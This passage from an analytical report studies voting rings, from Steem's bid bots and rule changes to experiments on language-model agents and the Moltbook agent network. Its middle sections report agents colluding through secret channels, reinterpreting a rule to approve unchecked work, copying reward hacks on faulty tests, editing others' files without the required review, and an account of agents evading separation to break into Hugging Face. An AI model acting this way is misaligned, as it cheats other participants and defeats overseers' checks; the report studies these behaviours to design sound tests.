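*R* − 1 ≥ (*M* − 1) × 2,895.

A post on Steem accepts votes for seven days, or 201,600 rounds. The condition holds for up to 70 posts, which corresponds to ten full-strength votes a day for that week. With 71 or more posts, even first place can go to the wrong post, depending on what the voters like.

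The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't prove that an ordinary week's ranking was wrong. But when Kiayias and colleagues simulated 300 honest players and 100 posts with randomly chosen preferences, only the top three posts finished in the right order. The real platform had far more than 70 posts a week, since bid bots alone promoted 2,225 in a day. So an auditor who finds mediocre posts at the top of the ranking can't assume that a ring put them there.

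To test the effect of rings, Kiayias and colleagues simulated 100 honest players with between one and 100 ring members. The ring members voted only for one post, which nobody liked and which started at the bottom of a list of 100. All players had equal stakes and enough time to vote at full strength. These settings allow a rough estimate of when the ring's post begins to climb. Honest players give a post half a vote each on average, so an ordinary post ends with the equivalent of about 50 full votes, and nearly all posts have between 43 and 57. The ring's post will therefore stay near the bottom with 40 ring members and reach the top with 60. Such a threshold fits the sudden damage that Kiayias and colleagues saw.

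The threshold is high because honest players in the model eventually vote on every post. A far smaller ring can reach the top where most posts get only a handful of votes. The model also leaves out money and downvotes and gives the ring only one post to promote. Kiayias and colleagues acknowledge that a ring that published several posts and optimised its votes could do better.

### The new rules of 2017 and 2019

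Steem's rules change through a hard fork, when enough of the elected witnesses adopt new software. Votes for witnesses are weighted by stake, and Li and Palanisamy found that the biggest lender to the bots was also behind the account with the most weight in those elections. All 27 witnesses that account supported ranked in the top 50. This does not show that the lender blocked any reform, but a sponsor who lets stakeholders write the rules should expect some of them to be earning money from the behaviour the rules ought to stop.

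Steem used a squared payout curve until June 2017, when it switched to a linear one. *Steemit Hardfork 19 Equality Overview* describes this as a change to "n from n^2". Under the squared curve, a user with 100 times another's stake could direct 10,000 times as much money when each voted alone on a post. Large holders had so much influence that some users experimented with cancelling those holders' votes by flagging the same posts, as *19 Witnesses (Out Of 68 Active) Are Now Running Steemd 0.19.0* describes.

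On 20 June 2017, Steem moved to the proportional curve. Steemit had promised in its announcement, *HF19 "Equality" Coming Soon* (2017), that influence would be directly proportional to Steem Power. The same upgrade made each full-strength vote four times as strong and raised the share of voting power it used from 0.5% to 2%, so that people who voted only ten times a day could use most of their influence.

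Both changes also helped self-voters. Under the squared curve, a small holder's lone vote on their own post had been worth almost nothing. Under the proportional curve, it was worth as much per token as anyone else's. Self-voters could also use up their voting power with about ten posts a day instead of 40. One user replied to the announcement that they loved the new system because they could pay themselves $10. The figures from Monteoliva Mosteiro and FireDream date from the proportional curve, so they support the calculation that self-voting and vote trading remain profitable under it. They don't show whether bots were rarer before June 2017. The count by Li and Palanisamy doesn't show this either, because it starts in March 2016 and gives one total for both curves.

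On 27 August 2019 Steem adopted three further changes, which *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* summarises:

- A new payout curve gave less to posts that would have earned under 20 STEEM and more to posts above that level.
- Authors and voters each got half of a payout, instead of three-quarters and one-quarter.
- Users could cast a few downvotes a day without using the voting power that earned them curation rewards.

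The new split made honest voting more attractive without reducing what a seller could earn in total. In the earlier example, authors who get 50 of the 100 STEEM will bid up to 50, and the bot's owner receives the other 50 or so as a voter, so the owner still makes about 100. But a person who votes on the merits now makes about 50 instead of 25, so selling pays twice as much as honest voting instead of four times as much. Smartsteem's *The Future*, a notice from a vote-selling service to its customers, fits this arithmetic. It told sellers to expect less income from sales and much higher curation rewards, and it warned buyers to expect lower earnings.

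Free downvotes added a risk for buyers, because other users could now cancel a purchased vote without giving up rewards of their own. Before 2019, every downvote used up voting power that could have earned a reward.

The new curve, by contrast, probably helped bid bots. Steemit called it "convergent linear", and it bends upward for small payouts and approaches a straight line for large ones. Somebody who scattered tiny self-votes over hundreds of comments would earn less than before, while an author who bought enough votes to push a post past 20 STEEM would earn more. In the replies to Steemit's announcement, one user advised buying votes to get every post to 20 STEEM, and another argued that the change made bid bots more necessary for authors. A supporter of the package answered that much depended on whether holders would withdraw the tens of millions of Steem Power they had lent to bid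 bots, and whether users would downvote the bots' customers.

### After the 2019 package

The evidence on what happened next is much weaker and consists mainly of users' recollections. The fullest account is *Let's talk about voting bots*, a post from about 2023 by Steve Palmer, a long-standing Steem user. Palmer writes that bots selling single votes gave way to a newer kind of delegation bot, which had by then dominated Steemit's list of trending posts for three or four years. Investors lend their Steem Power to the bot and publish a post every day, and the bot votes for each post. Many of these bots also pass on part of their curation rewards.

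This is a voting ring with a manager. The members pool their stakes, and each gets a daily vote regardless of what they post. Palmer complains that the need to post daily fills the trending list with things most people don't want to read. Li and Palanisamy searched for payments with a link in the memo, and their test would miss this arrangement because members don't pay for each vote. The loan of Steem Power is still on the public record, so an auditor could compare the lenders with the authors who receive votes.

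A commenter on Palmer's post says users ended the pay-per-vote bots by campaigning under the slogan "newsteem" and downvoting the bots' customers. Palmer agrees, but both remember the "flag wars" that followed as unpleasant, and Palmer thinks they drove many people away. If these memories are accurate, free downvotes did more to stop vote selling than the new curve did. But the curve, the split, the downvotes and the campaign all came at about the same time, so nobody can tell from memory alone how much each contributed.

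The community also split soon afterwards. In March 2020 a large group of users and developers left to start Hive, a separate blockchain that began as a copy of Steem. Another commenter recalls that some projects moved to Hive and others closed. A fall in the number of bots on Steem after that date could therefore reflect their operators leaving as well as the new rules.

Steemit is still online, and Hive continues as a separate chain, but neither has a later measurement to compare with FireDream's count. It is therefore unclear whether the 2019 package reduced the share of the pool that went to coordinated votes or only changed how people arranged them. One way to find out would be to repeat the count on both chains and include the votes that delegation bots cast for their own lenders.

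## Testing whether AI agents will collude

Steem's bots traded votes because people programmed them to. The owner of an agent built on a language model may tell it only to earn as much as it can, and nobody can predict from that instruction whether it will join a ring. Testing the agent alone doesn't settle the question, and Hammond and colleagues object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Some researchers have therefore recorded what agents do when placed together in games where they can coordinate. Few of these games resemble a reward pool, so a designer has to judge how far each result applies to one.

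### Five ways agents come to coordinate

Ten agents in the weekly vote could end up voting for one another in at least five ways:

- Their operator tells them to. The agents then need no messages and no trust in one another.
- They make an open pact. This takes a channel for exchanging promises, such as the public posts in which agents advertised vote swaps in Circle's contest.
- They return votes they have received. This takes repeated rounds, a record of who voted for whom, and some memory of earlier rounds.
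- They are copies of one model and make similar choices. If the model prefers posts in its own style, the copies will favour each other without knowing who wrote what.
- They imitate. An agent sees that others trade votes and get paid, and does the same.

A rule that blocks one of these may not stop the others. Removing the message channel prevents pacts, but agents can still vote for those who voted for them. Hiding the voting record doesn't stop copies with the same preferences from voting alike.

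### When returning a vote is worthwhile

Suppose two agents vote for each other every week. A vote costs the agent that casts it *c* and brings the agent that receives it *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. If either agent fails to vote for the other, the trade ends for good. Let δ again be the weight an agent puts on next week's earnings relative to this week's. An agent that keeps trading earns

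(*b* − *c*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

An agent that takes its partner's vote and withholds its own earns *b* once and nothing afterwards. Staying loyal is at least as good if

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which holds when δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

The threshold is the same when the agents take turns, with one voting this week and the other returning the vote next week. The agent voting this week gives up *c* now and receives *b* a week later, so it has a reason to continue as long as δ*b* is at least *c*.

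In the weekly vote, *b* is 10 units and *c* is zero, so any δ is high enough. The condition is more useful when agents could gain something else from their votes. Suppose the sponsor pays 4 units to any agent that votes for a good post, and an agent that trades its vote forfeits that payment. Then *c* is 4, and the trade lasts only if δ is at least 0.4. If a third agent offers 7 units for the vote, the threshold rises to 0.7. A market for votes therefore makes private pacts harder to keep, although votes sold there are no more honest than traded ones.

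For a program, δ depends mainly on how likely the two agents are to meet again and whether their instructions and memory connect one round with the next, rather than on impatience. An agent told to maximise its total earnings, with a 90% chance of facing the same partner next week, has a δ of about 0.9. If its operator clears its memory every week, it cannot punish a betrayal, so its partner loses nothing by cheating it.

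### Experiments with prices and with votes

The condition identifies which trades can last, but experiments are needed to learn whether agents find them. The earliest experiments, summarised in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), were about prices. Calvano and co-authors found in 2020 that programs learning by trial and error kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish and co-authors found the same for language models in 2024, and also found that harmless-looking phrases in the prompt changed how strongly the models colluded.

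Later studies narrowed these findings. The trial-and-error programs stopped colluding when they were paired with a new rival, because each had adapted to the one it trained with. Language models colluded even with models of a different size, but they generally colluded less when there were more sellers. In one kind of simulated market, an enforced rule against collusion worked, but telling agents in the prompt not to collude was unreliable.

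Size protects a pool less than it protects a market, because a voting ring needs only two members.

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a repeated vote for points. Over five rounds, AI agents proposed laws to deal with dilemmas about AI, argued for them, and voted. Each agent had one vote per round and could vote for itself. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and tied proposals earned 5 each. The agents could see all earlier votes and scores, and nobody assigned them allies.

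In groups of five copies of the same model, agents took 45% of their opportunities to vote for another agent that had voted for them in the previous round, compared with 16% in groups of ten different models. Part of this gap comes from group size. An agent that picked at random from the whole group, itself included, would return a vote 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% of the time in a group of ten. Reciprocity was a little over twice the chance rate among copies and 1.6 times the chance rate in mixed groups.

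Even the smaller difference is hard to interpret. Copies of Llama 2 gave 87% of their votes to themselves, and it is unclear from the published definition of reciprocity whether a repeated self-vote counts as a returned vote. Agents may also have kept voting for each other because they preferred each other's proposals. Hota and Jokinen ran each model only once per dilemma in the same-model groups and did not test those results for statistical significance. Their experiment makes it plausible that copies exchange votes more than different models do, but doesn't establish why.

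### When somebody offers the means

A common objection to experiments on collusion is that the researchers gave the agents the idea. This objection applies fully to Li and colleagues' simulated conference, where the ring members had instructions to help their ring.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents choose whether to collude. In four-player games, they offered an agent either a private message channel or private strategic hints to share with a partner of its choice. They described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could decline without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

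The refusals depended on how the offer was worded. When the offer still described private, exclusive access but no longer called it unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the eight larger models fell to between 0% and 16%. Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival made no difference to the eight open-weight models, but it cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%.

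The high acceptance rates are weaker evidence of a preference for collusion than they seem. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools that were open to every player, and the ten models that accepted the secret tools accepted the fair ones at least 95% of the time. These models may simply accept most tools. That doesn't explain the results for the two models that had refused, because under neutral wording they accepted the secret tools more often than harmless ones.

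The agents' use of the private channel is more informative. In a bluffing card game, partners with the channel challenged other players' claims 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6% without it, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In a reward pool, the equivalent would be a promise not to flag a partner's posts. The private hints had similar effects, but they told the players to protect their partners, so only the channel results show agents making the pact themselves. These games used four small models and three random seeds, and the agents knew the channel was meant to give them an advantage.

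### When nobody suggests it

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also removed the suggestion to collude. Its agents divided up tasks, such as software jobs, and were supposed to maximise a common score. In the control runs, all agents talked on one public channel. In the test runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel. The prompts were otherwise the same and gave no hint about what the channel was for.

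To measure whether the pair gained, Nakamura and colleagues used regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Then

coalition advantage = average regret of the outsiders − average regret of the pair.

The coalition advantage is 3 if both members of the pair got the best tasks open to them and every outsider could have earned 3 more points. The measure is based on what agents did rather than what they wrote. It also accounts for pairs that plan to collude but fail to carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

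The private channel increased the coalition advantage in 11 of 19 models, about what chance would produce. The average increase across all models was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment found no reliable gain from the channel alone. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage increased in 15 models.

The messages did score higher for collusion when the pair had a private channel. A language model rated them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rose by 0.51 points, a statistically significant increase. The increase may reflect ordinary teamwork, since on one of the three scoring scales a 2 still means coordination that could be normal. In one example that Nakamura and colleagues print, an agent tells its partner which job it wants and suggests that they avoid duplicates.

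Nakamura and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 mini with 50 random seeds instead of ten and found a significant gain of 2.18. They treat this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for standing out in the first set of runs. Overall, the experiment gives little reason to think that a private channel is enough to create a ring among agents with a common goal. But agents in a reward pool have competing goals and would profit from a ring.

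Agents can also learn to approve each other's work because the feedback rewards it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied pairs of agents that each did a task and then checked the other's, over ten episodes. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of that work. The logs were thousands of characters long, but the agents could exchange only about 1,000, so the rule required them to reject every time. However, the game awarded 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the work was correct, and the work was correct about 87% of the time. Accepting without the log earned an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rule earned 1.3.

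With Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted unchecked work in 65% of episodes, though never in the first. They wrote private notes after each episode, and after a few rejections that the game marked as wrong, they began to reinterpret the rule in those notes, though nobody had suggested it. Luo and colleagues call the behaviour collusion, but accepting earns a higher reward whatever the partner does, so the behaviour doesn't depend on reciprocity. A reward pool could teach voters the same habit if it rewarded them for agreeing with the final result and most posts did well.

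Cahyono used a version of this game to check that the reward caused the collusion. Pairs that never received the reward kept to the rule. When pairs started with blank memories and the reward switched on, the result depended on the model. Within five episodes, all 15 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs had accepted each other's unchecked work at least twice, compared with four of 15 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pairs and two of 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs.

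Agents sometimes help each other even without a reward. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate programming tasks in a shared workspace. An agent that needed a change to another agent's file had to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, the file's owner often made the change, despite having no shared reward and no instruction to help. Across four models, this happened in 58.8% of runs on one set of tasks and 95% on another.

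On tasks that offered both a safe and a harmful way to help, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed a team that was not present. Helpfulness might also lead an agent to grant a request for an upvote without asking for anything in return. But the favours in this experiment solved a real problem for a colleague who had no approved way forward, and a request for an undeserved vote lacks that justification.

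Agents have also coordinated unprompted outside research games. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a security evaluation set up a shared message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Learning from other agents' cheating

Once a few agents are trading votes, others may copy them. The largest study of such copying, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), looked at cheating on programming tests. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Every problem included a test with a wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could be honest by submitting the correct program anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which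 the instructions forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of members' submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence only explained what the system would accept, without recommending cheating, and the designers of a reward pool have to give participants similar information about what it pays for.

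In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents produced the records themselves. A problem that made cheating easy would have led to more cheats both in the record and afterwards.

Vaid's experiments with planted cheats avoid this difficulty. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. When the record showed one accepted cheat, the rates were 96%, 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

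Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. A warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84 when the record carried no labels, but 82% of agents cheated despite the warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

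In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

Vaid tested only programming, mostly with one model, and unlike vote trading, cheating at programming doesn't require a partner. The result is still relevant to how much information a pool should make public. A public table of votes and payouts would show agents a method that works and that the system rewards, as Vaid's record of accepted cheats did.

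### How close the experiments come to a reward pool

| Experiment | Did anyone suggest coordinating? | Did coordinating pay? | Main difference from a reward pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hota and Jokinen | No | Yes, if it helped a proposal win or tie | Points went only to winning or tied proposals |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Yes, as an offer that agents could refuse | Yes | Agents did not vote on each other's work |
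| Nakamura and colleagues | No, but two agents had a private channel | Only at the expense of the common goal | Agents were supposed to maximise a common score |
| Luo and colleagues, Cahyono | No | Yes, usually | Two agents gained together, with no outsiders competing for the reward |
| Choudhury and colleagues | No, but the approved route was closed | No | Agents changed files and did not vote |
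| Vaid | In most experiments, by planting a cheat | The system accepted the work | A cheat did not benefit the teammate who supplied the example |

None of these experiments combines repeated votes on other agents' work, a fixed reward pool in which outsiders lose when a ring gains, and a well-controlled comparison with honest voting. They only partly answer the objection about prompting. Agents do break rules together without anyone suggesting it when the feedback rewards it, and they do favours without a reward. Whether they would form a voting ring on their own remains untested, and models differ enough that a result for one may not hold for another.

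### A test for a planned pool

A designer can fill part of this gap by running a small copy of the pool before launch, with the same payout rule and the same information on display. The difficulty is telling a ring from two good authors who admire each other's work. Planted accounts help here. Each planted account votes for a randomly chosen agent one week and publishes a plainly poor post the next. An honest agent has no reason to vote for that post, whether or not the account voted for it. The designer can then calculate

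return effect = share of agents that vote for the poor post after receiving the account's vote − share that do so without having received it.

Suppose planted accounts cast 200 votes during the test and agents return 30 of them, or 15%. If 1% of the other agents vote for the same posts, the return effect is 14 percentage points. The planted accounts choose whom to vote for at random, so shared taste cannot explain the difference.

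The test needs several versions, each with fresh agents:

1. An honest baseline. Hide authors' names and past votes, close the message channel, and check that the better posts get more votes. Without an honest default there is nothing to compare later votes with. Cahyono had to abandon two market games because new agents did not compete in them to begin with, so he could not tell lasting collusion from habit.
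2. An opportunity without a suggestion. Restore the names, voting record, payouts and message channel that the real pool will have. The prompt should describe the rules and the agent's goal, and leave out any mention of allies, secrecy or trading.
3. The same opportunity with the reward removed. If agents still return votes, they are probably acting from habit or helpfulness, and a different payout rule may not change much. The agents have to be new because Cahyono's pairs often went on colluding after their reward stopped.
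4. Mixed model families. Compare a population of copies with a mixed population of the same size, so that group size cannot explain the difference as it may in Hota and Jokinen's experiment.

Mixing models may not prevent collusion. Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a new agent from another model family and left the reward in place. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

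Two additional runs make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the designer tells some agents to form a ring. If the measurements miss that ring, they would probably also miss one that formed unprompted. In the second, the record already shows a successful vote trade, to test whether agents imitate it. Small changes of wording had large effects on the models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested, so the designer should also repeat the main runs with several descriptions of the same rules.

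Planted accounts detect only the habit of returning votes. To find pacts among the agents themselves, the designer can count how often pairs exchange votes and compare this with the honest baseline, adjusting for each author's popularity. An author who normally gets 11 of 99 votes has about an 11% chance of a vote from any given agent, so a return rate of 11% would be normal for that author but high for an average one, who would expect 1%. The designer should log flags as well as votes, because a ring can also gain by marking down outsiders.

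Agents in the same run influence one another, so the designer should count runs, not agents, when judging how certain a result is. If 20 independent runs produce no ring, rings could still form in up to 14% of runs at the 95% confidence level. About 60 runs without a ring would lower that limit to 5%. The limit applies only to the models and prompts tested, and agents that recognise a test may behave differently. If owners can enter their own agents, some will instruct them to earn as much as possible, so the test should include agents with that instruction.

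## Reading the evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Experiments have not settled whether agents would form a voting ring on their own. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, provides evidence from outside the lab. Tens of thousands of agents posted there and could vote on one another's work with no experimenter in charge. Researchers have found plenty of coordination on the site, but most of it looks like people running many accounts.

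### Accounts, votes and karma

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, and cast upvotes and downvotes, and each account has a reputation score called karma. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes how readers can sort posts by "hot", "new" or "top", and how community owners and moderators can pin posts. The home page also had a "Top Pairings" leaderboard, which was based on karma, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

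An agent could register with a single request to the server, and a person then claimed the account by email and a post on X. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at intervals to work through a checklist, a cycle known as a heartbeat. Moltbook supplied its part of the checklist from its own server, so its operators could change what thousands of agents did by editing one file.

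Moltbook was not strictly a shared reward pool, because it paid nothing for votes and one account's karma did not reduce another's. But places at the top of a feed are limited, and accounts with high karma got more attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response to 95.8% of their posts, while 45.8% of all posts received neither a comment nor an upvote. At least one agent openly pursued karma. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists it among well-connected agents and reproduces its profile, which described it as "speedrunning Moltbook karma".

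### What the studies counted

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers Moltbook's first nine days. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) and *When Agents Talk* (2026), in which 10a Labs looked for security threats, each cover about two weeks of posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for 40 days. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) has the longest academic record, at 61 days.

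| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Comment links returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | 4.1% |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 1.09% |
| 10a Labs | 28 January to 13 February | 228,684 | Not studied | Not studied |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 27 January to 29 March | About 2.2 million | About 11.3 million | Not given |

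None of these studies measures vote trading directly, a serious gap for anyone looking for voting rings. The archive that Zhang and colleagues used has tables for agents, posts, comments and communities but none for individual votes. The other studies that analyse votes report how many votes a post received but not which accounts cast them. The evidence for coordination comes from comments, account names, timing and repeated text.

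### A few accounts held most of the karma

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of concentration, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder has everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the Gini of karma as 0.935 in some places in their paper and 0.966 in others, and either figure means extreme concentration. The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes, the median agent had 1 karma, and 53.9% of posts had no upvotes at all.

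Concentration alone is weak evidence of voting rings. Most agents soon stopped posting, and many briefly used accounts produce a high Gini coefficient even if every vote is honest. The account with the most karma is more suspicious. It had about 235,000 karma but only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could account for at most about 31,000 of that karma.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that somebody allocated this karma from outside. It may instead date from the first days, when some vote counts were plainly wrong. Zhang and colleagues recorded one post with 730,718 upvotes in a data set of 27,269 agents. They also found a post that described a flaw in the voting system and included code for sending 50 vote requests at once. If the server counted simultaneous votes from one account separately, one operator could have produced such a score alone.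 The highest count in the later data is much lower, so the site's operators may have corrected the totals or removed the posts, while some of the karma remained.

Upvotes also had little to do with what agents wrote. They correlated most strongly with the number of comments (0.317) and barely with the length of the post (0.063). Downvotes did little to correct this, with 19,340 on posts against 3.16 million upvotes. The ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so a voting ring on Moltbook would have had little reason to fear downvotes.

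### Duplicated and manipulative posts

Much of the site's content was repetition. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that one community, "general", held 63.4% of all posts, and that 64.1% of those were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. These commands therefore made up about 41% of all posts on the site. Zhang and colleagues traced one identical command to 2,411 posts under 136 agent names. 10a Labs documented two scripted campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

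Researchers who reported manipulation on Moltbook used the word for a style of persuasion, such as flattery, fear appeals or demands for obedience, so their figures do not measure vote manipulation. 10a Labs classified 12.88% of posts as manipulative and warned that its classifier may have included too many. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 17.3% of a large sample of posts and comments as manipulative.

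Among 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments, 10a Labs found 198 about karma and engagement, including criticism of the leaderboard. This was the second-largest topic. Direct requests for votes are harder to count. The clearest example is a set of 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", which Li found while grouping posts by meaning. Using a timing method, Li classed all of them as the work of human-prompted accounts.

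### Li's timing method and its limits

Li's method assumes that an agent running on a heartbeat posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval.

An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours has an average interval of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation of about 0.2. If its owner prompts it by hand, it might post at intervals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 1.5 and 18 hours. The average is still 4 hours, but the coefficient is well above 1.

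Li treated accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of posting accounts had too few posts to classify.

These percentages are unstable. In a version dated five days earlier, Li used a shorter period and a minimum of three posts, and classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In that version, accounts with irregular timing were also more likely to have owners without followers and to post promotional material. Neither association appears in the later version. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of behaviour, but the change also removes evidence that had supported the method.

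Li's main check relies on an unplanned shutdown of Moltbook. After researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site had left its database open, it went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's access key. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-run accounts returned first, which would confirm that the method tells the two groups apart.

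The check is weaker than it looks. Li writes elsewhere in the paper that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did. The 36.9% is also close to the figure from the earlier classification and well below the 54.8% from the later one.

A larger problem is that the shutdown makes a regular agent look irregular. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for 14 days, apart from one 44-hour gap. Its coefficient would be just over 1, which puts it in the human-influenced group. Li describes discarding intervals of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Without one, the gap alone would have made many of the agents that came back look human-prompted.

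Irregular timing can also come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts that were still active near the end of their study. Their median interval between actions was under four minutes, and one account performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to be prompting the agent. These intervals include comments, which Li left out, but they show that scripts working in bursts can fail a test of regularity.

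Li may still be right that people steered much of what made Moltbook famous. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests many owners were involved day to day. But the shares of autonomous and human-influenced accounts are too uncertain to use as estimates, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody can fully verify how autonomously the agents operated.

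Even a perfect timing test would not show that a voting ring was unprompted. An owner can give an agent a single instruction to trade votes, and the agent will then do so on schedule for weeks. Its timing would look autonomous even though its owner had ordered the cooperation.

### Who was behind the coordination

Each claim of farming on Moltbook could involve one operator, agents following instructions to cooperate, or agents cooperating unprompted. The best-documented farm appears to have had one operator, although it mass-produced comments rather than votes. Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of the first 405,707 comments, or 32.4%, nearly all of them on 5 February. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

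These accounts took about 12 minutes on average to answer new posts, which makes a 12-second gap hard to explain without a shared script. Faster bots watching the same feed might comment that close together by chance. The accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, which Li acknowledges could point to several operators. Three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues recorded, each with more than 580,000 points. This links the comment farm to the inflated vote counts, although it doesn't prove who cast the votes.

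The number of smaller operations is in dispute. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, based on similar names, simultaneous activity and duplicate posts. They interpreted these agents as groups of puppet accounts with a common owner. Li found that 31% of agents were in groups of three or more with the same base name, but one of the largest groups shared the name "Gpt", which unrelated owners could easily have chosen.

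Zerhoudi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, writing that there were no bot farms because only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled more than one agent. That inference goes too far because an operator can open an X account for each agent, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. Comparing wallet addresses in the agent registries that Xiong and colleagues examined has the same weakness. Wiz examined the exposed database and found about 17,000 human owners behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each.

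The "Karma for Karma" posts from 118 agents use identical words, so they are more likely to come from one operator or shared instructions than from unprompted cooperation. The posts are also only offers, and without records of individual votes, nobody can tell whether another agent accepted one.

People certainly told some agents how to vote, but not always to create a voting ring. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told their agents to upvote everything they found interesting and to follow any agent they had upvoted several times. If following an agent brings more of its posts into view, these instructions could turn a few early upvotes into a lasting habit of upvoting the same agent. An auditor who saw only the votes might mistake that habit for an agreement between the agents.

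None of these cases convincingly shows agents forming a ring unprompted. The closest thing to a shared preference is Li's finding that posts on topics that Moltbook's own instructions suggested averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for other posts. Agents with the same instructions may have liked the same themes. But the other posts were promotional much more often, so voters may have preferred posts that were not advertising.

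### Few agents returned a comment

If agents readily formed partnerships, who commented on whom should show some sign of it. Li found 68,207 links in which one agent had commented on another's post, and only 1.09% of them were reciprocated. Zhang and colleagues found 4.1%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3%. Li puts the usual figure for human social networks at 20 to 30%. Some of the human figures measure other things, such as following on Twitter, so the exact ratio between human and agent reciprocity means little, but all three studies found far less reciprocity than people typically show.

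Such a low rate of mutual commenting counts against the idea that language-model agents drift into mutual support whenever they share a platform, but it doesn't rule out small rings. Li's 1.09% amounts to 371 pairs of agents that commented on each other. A ring of ten agents that all support each other contains 45 pairs, so those 371 pairs could include eight such rings. The 18,855 mutual pairs that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted could include hundreds. Missing data also lower the measured rate, because a link looks one-sided if the reply is absent. Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of comments.

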